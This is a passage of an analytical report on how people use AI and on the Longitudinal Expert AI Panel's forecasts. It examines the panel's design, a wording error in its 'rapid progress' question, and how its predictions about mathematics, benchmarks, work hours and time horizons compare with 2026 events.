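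This avoids one weakness of surveys, since Claude applies the same definition of automation to everyone. But its answers can be wrong, like the labels in REALM, and here a model is also rating its own success. It has no information about whether the user later found a mistake or discarded the answer.

Each company also sees only its own customers. In the June 2026 edition, personal uses made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026). OpenAI's study of consumer accounts, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Neither company's figures describe how people use AI in general, and averaging them would not fix this. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* points out that outsiders also don't know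 how much of ChatGPT's traffic comes from a small group of heavy users.

Data from a product's users leaves out people who never use it. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) argues that developers who learn only from current users will overlook what everyone else needs. Surveys can include them. In Rethink Priorities' survey, the most common barriers were worries about privacy and security (37% of adults) and not knowing enough about language models (35% of adults, and 55% of older people).

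In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had lacked information about Claude's effects outside conversations, and it reported the first results of a user survey it had started in April. Most respondents said Claude had made them more productive, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026). These answers have the same problems as other self-reports, and the survey probably missed people who had stopped using Claude because they found it useless.

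The tasks scientists use AI for most can differ from the ones they consider most important. In November 2026 Anthropic published a study of 207,049 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, although Anthropic estimated that researchers spent only 27.6% of their time on it. The scientists it surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than data analysis. Scientists may use Claude most where it is easiest to use, since they can paste in a table of results but can't have it collect samples from a river.

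## The expert panel and what it predicted

Open Philanthropy spent more than half of the call's money on a grant for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects experts' forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, began sending out questions in June 2025 and published the first results on 10 November 2025, two years after the call opened.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains the design and reports the first three waves, or rounds of questions. The institute planned a wave every month for three years, but the tenth ended in July 2026, so the pace has been closer to one every six weeks.

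"Longitudinal" means the institute goes back to the same people to see how their views change. The first question it repeated was about AI's impact on society by 2040, which it asked again in Wave 8, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### Who is on the panel

The 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists, and 119 people from think tanks and other policy organisations. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence agencies. Their record is in geopolitics and may not carry over to AI.

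Murphy and colleagues looked for prominent people whom "policymakers would be most inclined to consult", not a random sample of people who know about AI. Of the 68 economists, 54 are professors and 30 work at one of the top 50 institutions in their field. Among the computer scientists, 41 are professors, nearly three quarters of them at top-20 institutions. The policy group includes staff from Brookings, RAND, Epoch AI, GovAI and AI Now.

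Choosing experts by prominence is a sensible way to find out what a government would hear if it sought advice, but prominent experts are not necessarily accurate forecasters. A professor may be famous for work that has little to do with predicting how fast companies will adopt a product. The policy group is the largest, with 35% of the experts. Some of its organisations exist because their founders expected AI to matter a great deal, while others, such as AI Now, are known for criticising the industry's claims.

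The four professional groups mostly gave similar answers, so giving economists more weight and policy researchers less would barely change the medians. The institute compared pairs of groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20.

This check can't detect a bias that all four groups share. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and economists or computer scientists who think AI is overrated may be less willing to do that every month. To measure any such bias, the institute would need forecasts from people who turned down the invitation.

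Not everyone answers every wave. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The expert response rate was 82%, ranging from 75% for the industry group to 88% for the economists. These rates are high for a long survey, but the experts most likely to skip it were those at AI companies, whose views are the hardest to get elsewhere.

The public group's forecasts call for more caution because the group largely consists of people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies. The institute weighted their answers to match the US population, but weighting can't correct for everything that makes people who enjoy long forecasting surveys unusual. Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless answers explained the public's forecasts by comparing members who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither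 set of members systematically expected more AI progress than the other.

### How the panel makes a forecast

One question in the first waves was what share of all work hours in the United States generative AI would assist in 2030. The institute asked panelists for three numbers. It will determine the correct answer from a future version of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, or from a similar study chosen by a group of experts.

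Suppose a panelist gives 9%, 18% and 30% as her 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile. She sees a one-in-four chance that the true figure will be below 9% and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 30%, and she thinks it is equally likely to fall above or below 18%. The 30% is invented for this example, but the median expert did give 9% and 18%. Even that expert's 25th percentile was more than twice the estimated level at the time.

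The 18% that the institute reports for "the median expert" is the median of all the experts' median forecasts. It doesn't show how unsure each expert is or how much the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues therefore also estimate a full distribution of possible outcomes for each expert and combine these into one distribution.

A simplified example shows how experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other add up. One expert expects 10% and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) within each forecast is 100. Each forecast is 10 points from their average, so the variance between them is also 100. The pooled variance is 200, half from each source. In the real panel, 49% of the variance came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them, so the spread of the experts' medians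 reflects only about half of the total.

The panelists also write down their reasons, which came to 1.7 million words across all groups over three waves. Experts averaged 92 words per answer, and superforecasters tended to write more. These explanations are useful because two people can give the same number for opposite reasons, as happened several times in later waves.

For other questions, panelists give the probability of an event, the date by which something has an even chance of happening, or a forecast that depends on how fast AI progresses. For a few, they divide 100% among several descriptions of the future. The institute reports averages for these, since medians would not add up to 100%. It has also asked people to list AI's main limitations in their own words and turned the most common answers into a question for the next wave.

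### Work

The survey gave experts a misleading starting point for work hours. Its figure, that AI assisted 2% of US work hours in late 2024, came from an early version of the St. Louis study. That estimate was later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%.

The error probably lowered the forecasts. A prediction-market page that reproduces the question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, lists the experts' median forecasts as 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. The 2025 forecast is double the mistaken 2% baseline, but roughly equal to the level the revised study gives for 2024. The 2030 forecast is nine times the mistaken baseline, but only a little over four times the revised figure of 4.1%. The answers alone don't show whether the experts were predicting a rate of growth or a level. With the correct baseline, they would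 have said about 37% for 2030 if they expected ninefold growth, but still 18% if they had a level in mind.

The measure also doesn't capture how much the assistance helps. Someone who spends an hour with a chatbot and gains nothing counts the same as someone who finishes in half the time. Merali's trials and the Danish records suggest that widespread use and large gains don't necessarily occur together.

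The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if it followed its earlier trend.

### Mathematics, papers and drugs

Wave 2 was about science. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven major unsolved math problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them by the time the panel answered. The experts' median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

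Together, these numbers imply that the yearly chance of success rises over time. If success hasn't come by the end of 2030, a forecaster who holds all three views should see an even chance of it in the following ten years, because 40 of the remaining 80 percentage points fall in that period. That is nearly 7% a year, compared with about 4% a year between 2027 and 2030.

Behind the 60% was a lot of disagreement. A quarter of experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

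The history of the problems supports a probability below 60%, though not an extremely low one. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year, which implies about a 45% chance of at least one more by 2040, with or without AI. But one event is a very weak basis for a rate, and the six remaining problems may be harder than the one already solved. To go below 30%, a forecaster has to give weight to that difficulty or expect little help from AI.

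The strongest reason for a high forecast is the phrase "substantially assist". By 2040 nearly every mathematician may work with AI, in which case almost any solution would count, even if a person supplied the central idea. A forecaster who expects this but no speed-up could still answer 45%. Expecting even a modest speed-up as well would raise the answer above 60%. So the gap between the two camps may come partly from how they read the question, and not only from how good they think AI will become at mathematics.

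The panel also forecast scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days. The median expert predicted 75% by 2030, and 23% of experts predicted at least 90%.

In physics, materials science and medicine, experts expected about 30% of papers to engage with AI in 2030, up from 3% in 2022. A paper can engage with AI without AI having improved the research, so this forecast is about how widely the tools spread.

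The drug question comes closer to measuring a real benefit. The panel predicted what share of sales from recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. The median forecast for 2040 was 25%. A quarter of the experts said at least half, and another quarter said about a tenth or less. A drug often takes ten years or more to go from discovery to approval, so many of the drugs that will decide this question must be discovered by around 2030, with fairly near-term AI.

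### Energy and investment

The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, from a baseline of about 1%. In Wave 4, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the panel also forecast the total capacity of data centres of 100 megawatts or more worldwide. The median expert predicted 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The International Energy Agency's projections ranged from 62 to 108 gigawatts.

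Forecasters who gave similar numbers interpreted the construction very differently. Some attributed it to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without companies having to hire more people.

Experts expected private investment in AI to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030. This measure covers only certain private deals and leaves out what listed companies spend on their own research and data centres, so it is a poor guide to total AI spending.

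### Whether AI will speed up AI research

The institute designed Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, around the idea that AI could improve AI development and set off an explosion in capabilities. It used several indirect measures.

The experts forecast the best model's score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that 2030 level soon after the survey closed. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% for 2030.

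The panel also forecast hiring at the 15 largest technology companies. In 2019 and 2023, about 15% of their new hires had no more than a year of experience. By the time of the survey, the share had fallen to 7%. The median expert expected it to change little, reaching 7.8% in 2040, while superforecasters expected 10%. One forecaster thought companies could replace beginners with a mix of contractors and AI tools, while others blamed the wider economy. Either explanation could lead to the same forecast, so it is weak evidence that experts expect AI to take over junior work.

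The panel also predicted the value per employee of the top AI companies. The median expert expected it to rise from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. That is growth of about 7% a year until 2030 and 5% a year after that, which is within the normal range for successful companies. If AI were about to do most of the work of building better AI, these companies would probably become much more valuable, need fewer people, or both.

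Forecasters made bolder predictions about very small companies. The institute asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave a 5% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. Five people probably couldn't run a company worth that much unless AI did nearly all the work, although investors might also value a tiny company that highly because of one promising idea.

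None of these measures directly shows how much faster research is going. A company could double its pace of discovery while its staff, share of beginners and valuation stayed the same.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. The table gives some of the largest differences.

| Forecast | Median expert | Median member of the public |
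|---|---:|---:|
| US work hours assisted by AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Best score on FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Sales of new US drugs from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 15% |

For driverless cars, even the public's 12% would be a huge change from the 0.27% of trips they provided in late 2024.

The public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of comparisons, more in 21%, and about the same in the rest. But the two groups' predictions overlapped a lot. If you pick one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert will have predicted faster progress only roughly 58 times in 100. On the question about tiny companies, the public predicted faster progress than the experts, giving the event an even chance of happening by the end of 2031.

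Experts also expected AI to be more important by 2040 than the public did. On average, experts gave a 63% chance, and the public 43%, that it would matter at least as much as electricity or cars, the institute's standard for a "technology of the century". Experts gave a 32% chance, and the public 22%, that it would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution.

Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts and expected slightly less progress where they differed. In Wave 4, they predicted 86 gigawatts of large data centres, compared with the experts' 92, and expected the three tiny companies a year later. Superforecasters and experts disagreed much more about human extinction in the institute's earlier tournament.

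### The leaders of AI companies

Murphy and colleagues found a much wider gap between the panel and the heads of AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That May, he said unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought artificial general intelligence would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. Elon Musk agreed with someone who wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and suggested five to ten years, possibly closer to five.

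These statements are hard to compare with the panel's forecasts. The panelists answered fixed questions and gave a range, while the company leaders chose their own subjects and used terms such as "general intelligence" that each of them may define differently. The leaders were also speaking to investors, customers and governments. The forecasts for jobs are the easiest to compare, and the panel's forecast of 2% growth in white-collar employment is incompatible with Musk's prediction.

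If company leaders knew something that outsiders did not, the panel's industry experts should have sided with them, but they did not differ much from the economists. However, only 20 of these 76 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. People inside the leading laboratories may still see things very differently.

A later survey suggests that people who work at AI companies expect more of AI than others do, at least at Anthropic. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's staff with other Americans. Ninety-one percent of the staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own.

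Some of this gap probably exists because Anthropic employs many programmers, and programming is among the things AI does best. People who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to join an AI company. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat "industry" as one group. Company leaders also did better than their critics expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judged them only a little too optimistic and superforecasters the furthest behind.

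### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

The expert panel did not predict a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, although that was the most widely repeated result from the first waves.

The institute wrote three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant but changes little. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The third lies in between. In the original paper, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the middle one.

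The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Each answer is therefore a predicted share of votes rather than a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might give that candidate a 90% chance of winning, and working out one number from the other requires knowing how uncertain the pollster is.

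Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem within days of publication. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous titotal, gives the fullest account. Titotal discussed the problem with the institute and separated three questions that the paper had conflated: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to pick "rapid" as its most common answer, and how many panelists will pick it, which is the question used in the survey.

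Even for an expert who reasons perfectly, the probability of rapid progress can differ from the share of panelists she expects to choose "rapid". For example, she might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 90% of panelists to recognise it if it comes and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is then 36% (23% of 90 plus 77% of 20). This is also her best answer, because the institute scores the question by squared error, which rewards giving the average. If the penalty grew in proportion to the error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the likelier outcome.

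An expert's own forecast can't be worked out from the published number without knowing what she expected of the other panelists. If an expert with the same view of her fellow panelists answered 23%, she must think rapid progress only about 4% likely. If she expects just 10% of them to choose "rapid" wrongly, her own figure is about 16%. If she thinks the panel will be reluctant to admit that progress was rapid, with 60% choosing "rapid" when it is true and 5% when it isn't, her own figure is 33%.

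However, many panelists probably answered the simple question instead. The item was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and did not repeat the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it. If everyone had misread it the same way, 23% would be the right number. Nobody knows how many did, so recalculating can't fix the result.

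The institute corrected the wording, though copies with the old sentence are still online. The paper now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute also defended the design. Ezra Karger, an economist who helps lead the project, argued that the institute needs questions it can score later, and that people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, which a panel vote would settle. He also thought it was useful to ask what the group would conclude, because this separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from an estimate of everyone else's.

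The first argument is a good reason to ask about votes, but not to leave out the simple question. titotal suggested asking both, which would have added a few lines to a very long item. The second argument is weaker, because an expert who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" might believe that rapid progress has an even chance, or that the panel will answer more or less at random.

Karger also objected to calling the error important, since it affected one of 18 questions and each of the paper's five main findings had other support. titotal accepted that the error did not undermine the rest of the paper. But only a handful of the questions were about AI progress in general, and the affected question was the closest to what most readers wanted to know. Karger has a good case on the comparison with company leaders, because the jobs forecasts show the same gap without that question.

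The correction does not address another of Bouchard's criticisms. Bouchard thought it extremely unlikely that AI would have all the abilities in even the slow scenario by the end of 2030, and suspected that presenting it as the low end had pushed people's answers up. That scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, although slowly and with occasional help. Experts who expected less could still choose "slow" as the nearest match, but the scenario may have influenced their answers anyway. Bouchard's evidence was mostly about robots, however, and forecasts for household robots are a poor guide to how quickly AI will improve at programming or research.

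A smaller dispute about wording followed Wave 5, in which the institute asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting ability. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, which recruits superforecasters, objected to the word "bullish" in the institute's summary and pointed readers to the full report. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. But both disputes started because a short summary gave a stronger impression than the survey it described.

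### Health, growth and life satisfaction

Since then, the panel has covered robotics, the economy, and security and geopolitics. Wave 9 covered catastrophes and other serious harms, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered AI's benefits, and its results are in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

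Most of these forecasts are conditional. The panelists assumed slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030 and then predicted what would follow. The forecasts don't depend on how likely each scenario is, so the mistake over the 23% doesn't affect them. But the mistake does mean that nobody can use the 23% to combine them into one overall forecast.

| Median expert forecast | Recent level | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
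|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

These differences are larger than they may seem, because the scenarios only describe AI up to 2030. A world with slow progress until then would still have 20 years to improve its AI before 2050, and 70 before 2100. Experts who expect a ten-year gap in life expectancy in 2100 must think that a slow start means weaker AI for a long time, or that the two worlds differ in other ways too. The gap therefore may not measure only what AI itself would add.

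Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would do much about the three diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. Several thought AI might help by reducing poverty. Many expected richer Americans to gain the most in life expectancy.

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. That is an increase of three percentage points. Merali's estimate of 20% over ten years implies a much smaller increase of 1.8 points a year, though it was for productivity and an earlier period. The experts also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%.

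They expected much less change in developing countries, where growth would be close to 6% even with rapid progress. These economies grew by 4.4% in 2025 and by nearly 6% a year in the 2000s. Some respondents argued that robots would bring factories back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty, in which workers leave farms for more productive jobs.

The institute also asked how much the average American chatbot user would want to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median expert said about $450 in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. An average like this can be very misleading. If 95 out of 100 users would accept $50 and the other five would want $8,000, the average is about $450, although none of them values AI at close to that amount. Forecasters who gave high numbers expected more heavy users who would want large sums, while those who gave low numbers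 expected new, casual users to pull the average down.

Panelists did not expect any of this to make people much more satisfied with their lives. In Gallup's world poll, people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the global average was 5.44 in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, and none went above 6.1 in any scenario. Their main reason was that the average had hardly moved during the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic or the recent inflation. Some also thought that the new wealth would go to too few people, or that many would lose their sense of purpose if AI did their work.

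## How the panel's forecasts compare with events

By December 2026, AI had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert on the panel had given a 10% chance that it would solve, or substantially help solve, at least one by the end of 2027. AI has also advanced faster than most of the panel's other forecasts about what it can do, as far as anyone can check them. Few of the forecasts have reached their target dates, and most of those about how widely people use AI are still unresolved.

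### How to score a forecast

Murphy and colleagues use the Brier score for probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens (0.9 squared) and 0.01 if it doesn't (0.1 squared). A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

On average, forecasters get the best (lowest) score by giving the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 10% likely can expect a score of 0.09 for answering 10%, because 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she answers 30% instead, she can expect 0.13.

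If an event forecast at 10% happens, that is weak evidence against the forecast, since such events should happen one time in ten. If a forecaster gives 10% to a hundred events and ten of them happen, her average Brier score is 0.09 and she has done well. If thirty happen, her average is 0.25, the same score she would have got by answering 50% every time.

A run of surprises is much stronger evidence. Out of ten independent events with a 10% chance each, three or more will happen about 7% of the time, and five or more about once in 600. Forecasts about AI are not independent, however. If models improve faster than expected, they will probably beat the forecasts for mathematics, programming and science alike, so five surprises may all come from one mistake about the pace of progress. But that mistake would probably affect the panel's remaining forecasts too.

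### Two Millennium Prize Problems

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal AI system produced a proof that they can break down. The company also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

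A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof while working with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also just announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes.

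However, the panel's question is not formally settled. The Forecasting Research Institute will count it as a yes only if there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI found a solution or that people found one with substantial help from AI. If people share the credit, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have made it without AI. Without a credible report from Clay by 31 December 2027, the answer for that date is no.

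The Clay Mathematics Institute has come close to making such a report. It wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own evaluation would be "deliberately unhurried". On 4 December, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), it called the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of enormous historic significance. But it wrote that its rules require broad acceptance based on human understanding, and that this would be arduous to reach.

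A yes still seems much more likely than a no. Clay has more than a year to confirm either solution, and the question does not require it to award a prize. The test for AI's contribution should not be hard to pass either. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline and OpenAI's mathematicians in its summary, but the question allows for contributions from both. The case for AI's contribution is even clearer for the Riemann hypothesis, because 17 million lines is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

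The median expert's score for 2027 will be 0.81 if the answer is yes and 0.01 if Clay takes too long. Anyone using the score to judge how well the panel understood AI should therefore check why the question resolved as it did.

The 10% forecast probably understates how likely the experts thought it was that AI would find a proof, because many panelists who gave low probabilities misread the question. According to LEAP, they pointed out that Clay must wait at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and thought this made a yes by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. But the question required only a report of a solution, not a prize. The size of the understatement is unknown because other low forecasts rested on doubts about AI itself. Some panelists thought language models could not produce the new concepts these problems would need.

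Panelists who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, who suggested in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, not DeepMind, produced a solution after 20 months. One expert who gave a low probability cited Clay's president, who in June 2025 thought AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems.

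How much a second solution counts against a forecast depends on whether the forecaster expected the problems to be solved independently. If they were solved independently and at a steady rate, a 10% chance of at least one solution would imply only about a 0.5% chance of two or more. But an expert could reasonably have thought that AI had a 10% chance of becoming good enough by 2027, and that if it did, several problems would be solved quickly. A second solution wouldn't count against that expert's forecast. The panel forecast only the first solution, so its forecasts can't show how many experts thought this way.

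### Benchmarks

The clearest test is FrontierMath, because the first forecast's target date has passed. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 31% at the end of 2025, with a one-in-four chance of more than 41.3%. The actual score was 40.7%, according to a review of forecasts by Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. That is mildly surprising because it is close to the 41.3% threshold.

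Murphy and colleagues score numerical forecasts by their distance from the result. For the median, each point of error adds 0.5 to the penalty. For the 75th percentile, each point adds 0.75 if the forecast was too low and 0.25 if it was too high, and for the 25th percentile these weights are reversed. The result was 40.7%. The median expert's forecasts for the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile were 23.3%, 31% and 41.3%, so the penalties are 4.35, 4.85 and 0.15, or 9.35 in total. The public's forecasts were 20%, 27% and 35%, for a total of 16.3. The experts were too cautious, but much less so than the public.

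The panel's next FrontierMath forecast is a best score of 55% at the end of 2027. The best score would have to rise about seven points a year to reach that, but it rose more than 21 points between April and December 2025. Some panelists argued in 2025 that the fastest progress on the benchmark was already over.

The panel did worse on LiveCodeBench Pro, where GPT-5.2 reached the median expert's forecast for 2030 soon after Wave 4 closed.

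### Work hours and electricity

The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 4% of US work hours at the end of 2025. The underlying survey is nationally representative and relies on respondents' reports of their own use. The version cited in the question had 3,216 respondents. The midpoint of the survey's revised estimate for November 2024 was already 4.1%, so American workers had probably reached the panel's forecast 13 months early.

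The forecast could still be right if use then stopped growing, but this is unlikely because Pew found that chatbot use rose a lot between 2024 and early 2026. Executives told Yotzov and colleagues that they used AI for 1.5 hours a week, which is about 4% of a 40-hour week, but they worked in several countries and may use AI more or less than their staff.

Much of this error probably came from the mistaken 2% baseline. The question's published text gives 2% as the average of a range from 1.3% to 5.4%, but the midpoint of that range is 3.35%. A panelist who expected use to double in a little over a year would have answered 4% starting from 2%, or 6.7% starting from 3.35%. The error is therefore poor evidence that experts underestimate how fast people adopt AI.

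The 2027 forecast of 8% will be a better test, though still an imperfect one. Reaching 8% from 4.1% would require growth of about 25% a year. If the survey again reports a range, the institute will use the midpoint. The last range was five percentage points wide, more than the increase the panel predicted between 2025 and 2027.

The first electricity forecast is also for 2027. The median expert expected AI to use 4% of US electricity that year, up from about 1% in 2024, and 7% in 2030. AI's share would therefore grow by nearly 60% a year until 2027 and about 20% a year from then until 2030. Superforecasters expected 3% in 2027. The question covers only servers specialised for AI, so the more common estimates for whole data centres can't settle it. There are no official statistics on AI's share, and the institute may have to ask at least three experts to estimate it.

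### What the panel expected in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked again in Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026) how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale it used, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century.

Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and their most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century". The public's forecasts barely changed.

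About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. These forecasts can't be scored, because the institute considers the question too subjective to resolve, but they do show that experts and superforecasters were already raising their expectations months before the two proofs.

The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The institute defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they did, the median expert expected it to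 happen by 2050 and gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2039. Superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the milestone isn't reached this century. An expert who held both median views would give it only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and wouldn't reach an even chance until about 2057. The definition also makes the date later, since AI lagging in a single occupation would delay the milestone, however much it had changed the others.

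### Eight-hour tasks

Wave 8 included a question based on METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours.

The panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success. This is shorter than METR's best-known figure, the horizon at 50% success, because tasks must be easier for a model to succeed more often. The median expert thought a model would have an even chance of reaching eight hours at 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster gave 2028, and the median member of the public gave 2037.

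The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

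The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. An increase from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, while an increase from 3.4 to eight hours in 2030 means doubling about every two and a half to three years. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but more likely, many answered the two questions separately.

Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. That figure is for 50% success on a newer, harder set of tasks, so it doesn't show that a model has passed the panel's mark of eight hours at 80% success. A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would reach that mark only if its 80% horizon were at least 30% as long.

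The 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes in May and must double about 1.4 times to reach eight hours. If it grows as fast as the 50% horizon, that takes about five months, which would have put the milestone in October 2026. At half that speed, the milestone would come in March 2027, still well before the dates that experts and superforecasters gave. Progress would have to slow far more than that for 2030 to be right.

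A METR employee, who was much closer to the evidence than the panel, was also too cautious in forecasting software engineering in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), the employee wrote that forecasts they had made on 14 January already seemed "much too conservative" a month later.

### The dispute over "bullish" superforecasters

In Wave 5, the panel predicted when an AI system would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. The benchmark tests probability forecasts of events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates others from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices, according to Epoch AI. The median superforecaster expected AI to win by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In a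 summary on 23 February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute called superforecasters the most bullish group.

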